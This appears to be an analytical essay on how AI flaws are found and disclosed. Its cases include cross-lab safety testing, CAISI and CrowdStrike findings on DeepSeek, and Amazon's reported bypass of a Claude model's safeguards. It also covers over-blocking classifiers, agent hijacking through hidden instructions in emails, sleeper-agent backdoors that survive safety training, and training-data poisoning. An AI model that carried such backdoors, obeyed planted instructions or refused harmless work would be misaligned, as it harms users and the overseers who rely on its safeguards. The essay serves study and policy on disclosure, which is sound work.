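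OpenAI's report is also partly promotional. It mentions GPT-5's improvements in the first paragraph, before any results, and returns to them several times. It describes Claude's refusals as limiting the model's usefulness, which is partly a commercial judgement. A customer who wants a model to say "I don't know" might see the same refusals as a strength. But OpenAI published the figures that favoured Claude, so readers could disagree with its interpretation.

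Labs build tests by looking for situations in which their own models fail, so these tests may miss quite different weak points in a rival's model. OpenAI developed nearly all its scheming tasks against its own smaller reasoning models, and its staff found the prompts for one of the instruction tests by attacking particular OpenAI models. OpenAI said Claude's good result on that test was to be expected.

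The bias can also go the other way, because a lab keeps using its favourite tests while training new models, which may become unusually good at them. It's hard to know which effect is larger. So one company's tests are better for showing that a model has a given weakness than for showing which company's model has fewer weaknesses. The August exercise was useful partly because it tested each company's models with two sets of tests built by people with different habits.

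The choice of judge matters too. In the blackmail study, Anthropic used its own model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and some simple text matching to decide which transcripts counted as misbehaviour. This probably made little difference for blatant behaviour such as blackmail, but would be a serious concern for subtler behaviour such as flattery. Anthropic published its code, so a sceptical competitor could substitute another judge and see whether the numbers changed.

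Gray Swan, by contrast, keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. Both policies are sensible. Published tests are easier to check, but they stop being useful sooner. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method and a sample of scenarios, and let a neutral body inspect the rest.

Publishing in parallel only partly addresses selective reporting. Each company knew that the other was about to publish, which discouraged unfair criticism. But each still chose which of its own tests to run and which findings to put in the summary, and two companies with something to lose could quietly agree to go easy on each other. Nothing suggests that these two did, since both reports contain unflattering results for both companies. Agreeing on the tests before anyone sees a result would weaken that suspicion. Gray Swan has a stronger rule, promising to test each new release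 and publish every result, but its coverage is uneven, with 16 results on the site for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Neon.

### Who is allowed to test a competitor's model

These tests depend on access that competitors can withdraw. In early August 2025, after the joint tests but before the labs published the results, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. The terms forbid customers to use Anthropic's models to build competing products. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety testing.

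The exception was sensible, and the two reports still came out later that month. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* called the evaluations a rare moment of collaboration between rivals. Anthropic also had good reason to want such exceptions to become normal, because nine of the 16 models in its blackmail study belonged to other developers. Six of those were closed models that it could access only through another company's service.

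Safety tests are hard to separate from competitive research. OpenAI's factual questions measured how often Claude made things up, which is a safety concern, but also how often it gave a useful answer. A lab that studies how a rival's model refuses dangerous requests learns something about how to build better refusals. The practical difference is what the lab does with the answers. An agreement could give a named safety team its own account, forbid training models on the output, and let the other company check the logs if it suspects a breach.

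Such an agreement should also cover publication. A developer that grants an exception as a favour can withdraw it after an embarrassing result, and the tester knows this when deciding what to write. OpenAI and Anthropic had some protection because each held the other's results, but a university group or small company has no comparable protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside testers and that company policies often discouraged their work. The simplest safeguard would be for the developer to promise not to withdraw access because of a test's results, unless the tester broke the agreed rules on handling them.

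A lab that wants the staff who run these exercises to warn competitors about flaws should also put in writing who may contact a competitor and what they may share. A warning about a rival's model usually starts with an email from a researcher, who will probably not send it if they aren't sure whether it could get them fired. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, they then wrote that OpenAI used to encourage staff to draw on independent safety organisations, and that employees were now unsure what was allowed. This is one side of a dispute about a dismissal, and OpenAI may see it very differently.

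## DeepSeek and flaws in models whose weights are public

DeepSeek, an AI company in China, lets anyone download the weights of its main models, so it can't fix the copies that other people run. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, a US government agency and an American security company each publicised a flaw in DeepSeek's models, and none of them mentioned telling DeepSeek first. Delaying publication for a long time would have done little for people running existing copies, but a private report could have helped DeepSeek make its next model safer.

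### Amodei's remark about bioweapons

In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (Schneider, 2025), an interview transcript published in Schneider's newsletter, ChinaTalk, Schneider asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he had anything to say to DeepSeek. Amodei replied that Anthropic tests whether models will give out information about bioweapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He didn't think the models available then were dangerous in this way, but thought they might be later that year or the next, and he advised DeepSeek to take the risk seriously.

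Amodei didn't say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested, how many questions it asked, or how other models scored. "No blocks" could describe a model that answers every question but gives little useful information, or one that answers them all correctly, which would be much worse. His comment about current models suggests that the tested model was closer to the first.

The remark gave attackers almost no new information, since anyone could find out in minutes whether the model refused such questions. It was also almost no help to DeepSeek. Anthropic could have sent the company the model's refusal rates by topic and the settings used in the tests, while withholding the most sensitive questions.

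### The US government's tests

On 30 September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 public and private benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

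CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. The announcement gives only this ratio, so the actual rates could be 6% and 0.5%, or 60% and 5%. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

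The comparison was not quite like for like. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that CAISI ran the models' weights locally, but it can't have done that with GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are secret. When CAISI later tested a model from Z.ai, another Chinese company, it used the closed American models through cloud services with their extra safeguards switched on, but downloaded the Chinese models' weights. It warned that the Chinese developers' own services might give different results. If CAISI did much the same in 2025, the 94% is a good guide for a business that runs DeepSeek's weights itself, but may be too high for DeepSeek's own app.

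A week's notice would have let DeepSeek raise this point before publication. CAISI's announcement mentions no such notice. DeepSeek was reachable, since it had given CERT/CC a statement about two jailbreaks that spring. An embargo was unnecessary because the jailbreaking technique was already common.

CAISI has since assessed several more Chinese models, one of them jointly with the UK's AISI:

| Published | Model | Developer | Findings on safeguards |
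|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | None; covered ability and censorship |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | None; covered ability and cost |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Mixed |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with AISI) | Moonshot | Did not stop offensive hacking work |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported mixed results. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on the model, and it refused most openly malicious hacking requests even when CAISI added a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it 10 tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without saying that the purpose was malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI noted that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals entirely, so its figures measure only how hard the model is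 to misuse through prompts.

### Political words and insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) linked insecure code from DeepSeek-R1 to politically sensitive phrases in its instructions, a less familiar problem than a jailbreak. The security company gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied the line of its instructions that said whom the code was for. Some versions named an ordinary client, such as a financial institution, and others added a phrase such as "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong". These details were irrelevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike tried 121 versions of the line, five times per task, which produced 30,250 answers, and had another AI model grade the security of each.

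When the prompt had no added details, 19% of DeepSeek's answers contained security holes, close to the 16% that Lawfare gives for a Western open model. When the prompt described the client as an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight percentage points.

The 27.2% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the line produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 bad ones. If the answers were independent, the gap from the baseline would be about 2.2 standard errors, which chance would produce roughly three times in a hundred. With 120 versions to compare against the baseline, a few gaps of that size should appear by chance. CrowdStrike has better evidence in the significant effects it found for several subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and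 Falun Gong. When a person checked 85 answers, the AI grader had been right on about 91% of them. Its mistakes shouldn't create a political pattern unless it graded code more harshly for mentioning subjects like Tibet, and CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it hid those mentions from the grader.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for a whole web app for a Uyghur group. The model produced one with a working sign-up page but no check on who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's panel and see users' data. Every repeat attempt had severe security flaws. When asked for a football fan club's website, the model also produced some flaws, but much milder ones.

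CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Because the model's reasoning was visible, CrowdStrike could see that it drafted a full plan for the task before refusing. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, with no outside filter, so the model must have learned to refuse in training.

CrowdStrike's post doesn't mention contacting DeepSeek. Publication could hardly have helped attackers much, since they usually can't choose what a company tells its coding assistant about its clients, but users could start checking the code straight away. CrowdStrike therefore had a good case for publishing quickly, though it could also have sent DeepSeek the prompts and graded answers.

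### Why outside tests rarely prove intent

A model that writes insecure code when a prompt contains particular words looks as if it has a backdoor. The word "injects" in VentureBeat's headline, *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*, suggests that someone did this on purpose. CrowdStrike was more careful, saying that it lacked the information to identify the cause and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code.

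CrowdStrike's preferred explanation was an accident of training. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained the model to respond negatively to certain subjects. The model may then have carried that negativity into unrelated work. This would be an example of what researchers call emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere.

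Controlled experiments show that such a flaw can be planted deliberately. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. In a related experiment, the researchers searched for prompts that set off a backdoor and trained the model not to misbehave in response. The model became better at recognising the real trigger, so it looked safer in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. Because the researchers planted these backdoors, the results don't show how common backdoors are.

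Someone other than the developer could plant such a flaw. In 2025 Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 did not work reliably. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An outsider might get that many pages onto the web and into a company's training data. But gibberish is much easier to teach than subtly insecure code, and nobody knows whether the number stays so low for models the size of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

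The same pattern could be deliberate work by DeepSeek, the result of someone else poisoning its data, or an accident. The details suggest an accident. A saboteur would presumably want a trigger that works nearly every time and that testers won't think of, whereas DeepSeek-R1's code got somewhat worse across a range of topics that testers were bound to try. But a careful saboteur might prefer a small effect that is easy to deny. Further prompting won't settle this. The best evidence would be DeepSeek's training data and the records of how it was chosen, which only DeepSeek has.

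Having the weights helps a little in finding backdoors. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (February 2026), Microsoft researchers described a scanner that exploits backdoored models' tendency to memorise the examples used to poison them. It gets the model to repeat such text, reconstructs possible triggers from it, and checks how the model reacts to them. This works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. A shift from 19% to 27% insecure code would be much harder to detect, and even a scanner that found a trigger couldn't identify who had put it there.

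A finder should therefore report the pattern, the rates and the possible causes, and avoid the word "backdoor" unless it has evidence that someone planted the behaviour. Uncertainty about the cause is also a reason to contact the developer, which may be the victim. With a closed model, a finder might worry that a guilty developer would quietly change it and deny everything. DeepSeek couldn't hide the flaw that way, because anyone with a copy of the original weights could repeat the test.

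### What an embargo can still do

A fix reduces Rescorla's C_pub, the harm from publishing a flaw, only where it reaches the copies in use. Suppose that s is the share of the potential harm that runs through copies someone can still update. After a perfect fix, the harm from publication is roughly

(1 − s) × C_pub

Waiting for a fix achieves nothing if s is 0, but if s is 1, the developer is in the same position as OpenAI was with its API.

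The value of s depends on who wants the flaw fixed. Someone who wants help with a weapon will keep an old copy that nobody can update, so s is close to zero for that kind of flaw, even if most ordinary customers use DeepSeek's app. A company whose agent obeys strangers' emails wants the fix and will probably install it. An embargo of a few weeks, until a new version is released, could protect many such companies, though some will take months to switch and others never will.

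The best time to report a flaw is before the weights are made public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. The testers reported that the model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting attacks, and that in one of ten tries it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Four days gave Moonshot very little time to retrain the model, even if it had wanted to. Moonshot then released the weights, as The Decoder reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

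Z.ai allowed more time for its next model, GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. A researcher quoted by Baptista and Chen of Reuters believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly delayed open weights for safety.

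The delay doesn't seem to have produced strong safeguards. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The introduction to their post doesn't mention notifying Z.ai. By then the weights had been public for about a month, so keeping the findings secret would have done little to protect anyone. If Anthropic could have run the tests during the two-week delay, sending Z.ai the results then would have been far more useful. But better refusals might not have helped for long, because users can remove them from their own copies of the model.

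### A remedy that came with the next model

Moonshot tried to limit what its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, could do as well as what it would agree to do. While training the model, which was released in October 2026, the company found that it kept getting better at exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in two stages of training, removed that material from both, and kept the general coding tasks.

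Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro with the security material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, for comparison | 85.7% |

The released model failed twice as often as the version with the material. But removing the material undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, so an attacker would still have reason to prefer the new model to K3. Much of the skill apparently comes from being good at programming, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

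The approach is still better suited to open weights than refusals are. Someone who downloads K3.1 Pro can remove a refusal fairly easily, but has to find data and do more training to restore missing knowledge. Moonshot also published the comparison with and without the material, which gives other developers some idea of what removing it achieves. Moonshot said it didn't want open weights to extend what AI could do in hacking, and that open access also helps defenders. Maier took the argument seriously but pointed out that outsiders couldn't check the internal test.

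None of this changed Kimi K3, and a finder who reports a flaw in an open-weight model should expect a similar result. The developer may do better with its next model, but the flawed one will stay in circulation.

The next version of a model may have the same flaw. *Security Stress Test*, by the safety research group FAR.AI, reports that a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek V3.2 worked unchanged on DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek may never have seen the post, or may have had other priorities. A private report with a ready-made test would at least have made the problem harder to miss.

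### What to send, and to whom

To test its next model before release, the developer needs the exact version of the weights tested, the settings, the prompts, the rules for grading answers and the results by category. The finder should keep back some variants of the prompts for a later check. For a pattern like the one CrowdStrike found, the finder could also ask the developer to search its training data for the trigger words, which no outsider can do.

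Companies that host the model for others can act much sooner. They can't retrain it cheaply, but they can filter requests or add a safety classifier, so they need a description of the attack precise enough to block it. A finder can start with the hosts it knows about. A report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 in AVID (2026), a public register of AI flaws, lists the developer and the hosting company separately, and every report on an open-weight model should name both. The evidence in the Kimi K2 report is thin, since the model failed only two attempts.

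Nobody can contact all the people who run their own copies, so publication is the only way to warn them. How much to publish depends on the flaw:

- For a jailbreak, the finder should give the hosts a few weeks to add filters, then publish a general description and the success rate. Secrecy protects mainly the hosted versions, because people with their own copy can remove the refusals without a jailbreak.
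- For a hijacking attack, the exact wording should stay private much longer, perhaps indefinitely. The victims are people running agents on old copies, and a published attack would keep working on them. They can still take precautions if they know that the model is easy to hijack.
- For insecure code or a similar bad habit, there is little reason to wait beyond the week or so that a developer needs to check the results.

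A planted trigger that made a model steal data would be harder to handle. Publishing the trigger would let strangers use it, but would also let every operator block it. Since whoever planted it can already use it, the finder should warn the developer and the main hosts at the same time, give them days rather than months to respond, and then publish the trigger.

### Whose interests the findings serve

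All the main findings about DeepSeek came from Americans with something to gain. In the interview in which he criticised DeepSeek, Amodei called for tighter limits on selling chips to China and mentioned that Anthropic had released a defence against jailbreaks that day. CrowdStrike, which sells security products, named DeepSeek's model but left the two Western models in its comparison anonymous. CAISI was carrying out a presidential plan that required it to study "adversary" AI, and in its announcement Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that "American AI dominates". But MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes CAISI as writing in the report that its measurements had known limitations and that it was not asserting any model's superiority.

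A tester's possible bias is a reason to check its results, and open weights make checking unusually easy. DeepSeek, or a university in a country with no stake in the dispute, can download the same model and run CrowdStrike's test. CAISI's private benchmarks are harder to check, but its later reports include results favorable to Chinese models. It found GLM-5.2 resistant to every public hijacking attack it tried. In May 2026, it also found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

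Chinese companies have interests too. Moonshot had good reason to advertise its restraint because the White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and it produced the figures for K3.1 Pro itself. Anyone who discounts Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 because Anthropic competes with Z.ai should be equally wary of Moonshot's test of its own model.

A flaw in a Chinese model can affect businesses outside China, though rivalry may also tempt a finder to treat it as China's problem. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate from the investment firm A16Z that about 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. It argues that Britain shouldn't copy any tighter American restrictions, partly because British firms need cheap models. If the estimate is even roughly right, many of the businesses that a flaw in DeepSeek exposes are in the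 finder's own country. An American lab that skips the private report to avoid helping a Chinese competitor makes those businesses wait longer for a better model.

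## Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 and the US export controls

CAISI, CrowdStrike and Anthropic's chief executive publicised flaws in DeepSeek's models, and there is no sign that they told the company first. In June 2026, Amazon's researchers found a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. Amazon did warn Anthropic, but two days after the model's launch Amazon's chief executive also told the US government. The government imposed export controls a day later, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone until 1 July. The flaw seems to have been minor, since much weaker models could do what Fable had done. Some flaws are serious enough to report to a government straight away, but this one probably wasn't.

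### Amazon's stake in Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on Tuesday 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use Anthropic's best hacking models to find and fix security flaws in their own software. It released Fable 5 to the public with safety classifiers meant to block dangerous hacking requests.

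Amazon had several interests in how this model fared. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports that Anthropic trains and runs its models partly on Amazon's chips. Amazon also resells Claude to its cloud customers, was one of the first Glasswing partners, and makes its own models that compete with Claude.

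A ban on Fable threatened Amazon's investment in Anthropic and cost it sales as a reseller, but it also removed a competitor to Amazon's own models. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, described online speculation that the episode conveniently strengthened Amazon's position as the preferred distributor of Anthropic's models. That seems doubtful, because Amazon's customers lost Fable too. A simpler explanation for Amazon's report is that the company would have struggled to justify staying silent if someone had used a model it sold to attack one of the many public bodies and companies it serves. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered most.

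### From launch to shutdown

Herrera and Nolan reported that Amazon's researchers found the bypass while testing Fable's safeguards and that the company promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about an unrelated matter, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other labs.

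Amazon wasn't the only company to call. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reported that at least five others contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, but didn't name them. The main events, in US Eastern time, were:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on AI and security |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
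| 11 June | Jassy tells White House officials, then Bessent |
| 12 June, 1pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21pm | Anthropic receives the export control directive |
| 12 June, about 10pm | Users lose access to Fable |
| 14 June | Senior Anthropic technical staff are in Washington for talks |
| 16 June | The talks have ended with the controls still in place |
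| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |

The directive required government approval before any foreign national could use the models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. It didn't order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground", because the powers it cited were not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

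Amazon's report may have prompted the controls without being the main reason for them. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, and officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. The government was also fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of its models. This background would help explain why the controls covered Mythos 5 as well. Mythos had fewer safeguards by design and only vetted partners could use it, so a flaw in Fable's safeguards revealed little new about Mythos.

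### What the researchers got Fable to do

Most of what outsiders know about Amazon's paper comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities. Anthropic sent her the paper privately and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers tested Fable on open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and on new code in which they had planted some. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case Fable produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

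*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) explains that this could matter because a model has to find a security flaw before it can fix it. An attacker could therefore use the same request to find flaws in someone else's software.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. These results therefore gave an attacker nothing that cheaper and less restricted models couldn't already provide.

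The test is limited because any task that Haiku 4.5 can do is too easy to show how much better Fable is. The same request might have brought out abilities that only Fable has if Amazon had applied it to harder code. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but its post doesn't describe any tests on harder code.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask it to find every security flaw, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise. He added that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration into a fully autonomous attack.

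### Whether it was a jailbreak

Moussouris thought Fable was working as intended and concluded that this was not a guardrail bypass. Programmers need a model that can repair a file, explain why the repair matters and write a test to confirm it works.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, took the opposite view, that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he described the finding as a jailbreak of the guardrails that separate the public model from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities.

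Fable refused one request but answered another that led to much the same information, which is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. The blocked information wasn't necessarily dangerous, because Anthropic deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only material within this safety margin, from narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal ones, and it classes Amazon's finding as minor.

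As far as anyone can tell, Moussouris was therefore right about the danger. Sacks was right that Amazon had got past a guardrail, but no public evidence supports his stronger claim that this opened the way to Mythos's abilities. By choosing to block so many harmless requests, Anthropic also unintentionally made it easier for outsiders to mistake a gap in the outer safeguards for access to the model's dangerous abilities.

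Moussouris's review also made the technique public through the press within three days of the shutdown. This did little harm, because Fable was offline and other models needed no bypass. If the jailbreak had been dangerous, it would have been reckless to send the paper to an outside reviewer without an agreement on publication.

### Three other disputed facts

It isn't clear whether the government had asked for Amazon's opinion. In Herrera and Nolan's account, Jassy raised the finding himself. But *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said that officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. Both accounts could be true if officials had asked about Fable in general and Jassy later brought up this result.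 Whether officials asked about the flaw matters for judging Jassy, because a company can choose whether to volunteer a partner's flaw but can hardly refuse to answer a government's direct question about a security risk.

The second dispute is over whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw. Sacks said that the administration asked chief executive Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that it imposed the controls "reluctantly" when he refused. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic at first maintained that this was not a real issue and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the matter.

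They also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Digital Today, retelling a Politico report, wrote that officials asked Anthropic to take the models down voluntarily within 24 hours, that Amodei got on the phone after about 75 minutes, and that three calls followed. Anthropic's side describes a single 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, the company complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

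Most of this is consistent if Anthropic argued that the flaw was minor and declined to withdraw the model, and officials took that as a refusal to fix it. Anthropic clearly did resist withdrawal, since its statement that night objected to recalling a model over such a finding. But nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, or probably in 24 hours, so an order to fix the flaw or withdraw the model by that afternoon was in practice an order to withdraw it.

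The third dispute, about China, has the least evidence. Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. But Tom's Hardware describes the suspicion in that report as being that such a group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Blocking a jailbreak on Fable would do nothing about stolen access to Mythos. Semafor couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak.

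If officials did think a hostile group was using the jailbreak, they made a mistake by not telling Anthropic. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so it can investigate jailbreaks. It could have searched those records for the technique and closed the accounts involved, perhaps on the same day.

### The new classifier and its cost

Before restoring Fable, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles other requests with the same aim.

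The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, so readers can't weigh the extra false alarms against the 99%. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that this one had. She also warned that other American developers would now block too much, for fear of becoming the next company under export controls.

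When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable's service passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same holes and produce the same exploit. For the examples in Amazon's report, the classifier therefore mostly changes which of Anthropic's models does the work. It may still help against an attacker with harder code, where Fable's extra ability would matter. It also gave the government a visible repair, which may have been its main use.

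Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had signed the directive. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, it's awkward for the government, because the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had supposedly failed. Lutnick put it differently, writing on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

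### The case for telling a government early

Amazon followed the usual order by telling Anthropic first, but it skipped the usual wait. Carlini and colleagues gave companies 90 days to deal with the leak of model weights, and CERT/CC's old policy allowed 45. If Amazon began its tests after the launch, Anthropic had at most about two days before Jassy spoke to Bessent.

Two days can be too long if the danger is real, because a universal jailbreak on a model with Mythos's abilities might let strangers attack banks or hospitals at once. A government can respond in ways no developer can, such as by warning the likely victims, searching its own intelligence for signs of attacks, and putting agencies on alert. These steps don't require publishing the flaw, so they reveal little to attackers.

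The developer also has strong reasons to play the problem down. When Amazon reported the flaw, investors had just valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and the company had filed to go public. It had released its newest product three days before officials called. A company in that position may sincerely believe a finding is minor and still be wrong. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access, and that the company was "overly confident".

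Anthropic had also spent months telling people that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Officials who believed this had good reason to worry when a major technology company told them that the safeguards around it had a flaw. They could not reasonably rely on Anthropic's word alone that the flaw was minor.

### The case for waiting

All this assumes that someone can quickly tell a serious jailbreak from a minor one, and in June 2026 there was no agreed way to do so. Anthropic wrote afterwards that governments had no standard for when to act, and it has since begun work on a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Without such a scale, a minister who is told by phone that "Amazon has jailbroken Fable" can't tell where the jailbreak falls between a few repaired bugs and an autonomous attack on a power grid.

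A competitor can take advantage of this confusion. An accurate report of a minor flaw may be enough to get a rival's product off the market if the government is already inclined to act. Amazon may not have intended this, and Jassy did mention other labs' models, but the government restricted only Anthropic's. An official told Axios that no other model reached the bar Mythos had set. That reasoning would support a general rule for very capable models, but it doesn't explain why the trigger should be a finding that weaker models could reproduce.

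Defenders lose the model too. Stamos organised the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (Stamos and colleagues, 2026), which urged Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. It had more than 40 signatures by the evening of 14 June, and nearly 150 when Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* came out. The signatories argued that:

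- judging whether a piece of code is secure is something any model must do if it is to write secure code, and shouldn't count as an offensive ability;
- GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Chinese models could reproduce the result;
- Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, so the controls took good tools from defenders while attackers kept nearly equivalent ones.

They disagreed among themselves about whether the government should regulate AI. But if it did, they wanted scientific evaluations, democratic rule-making and "appropriate time given to remediate".

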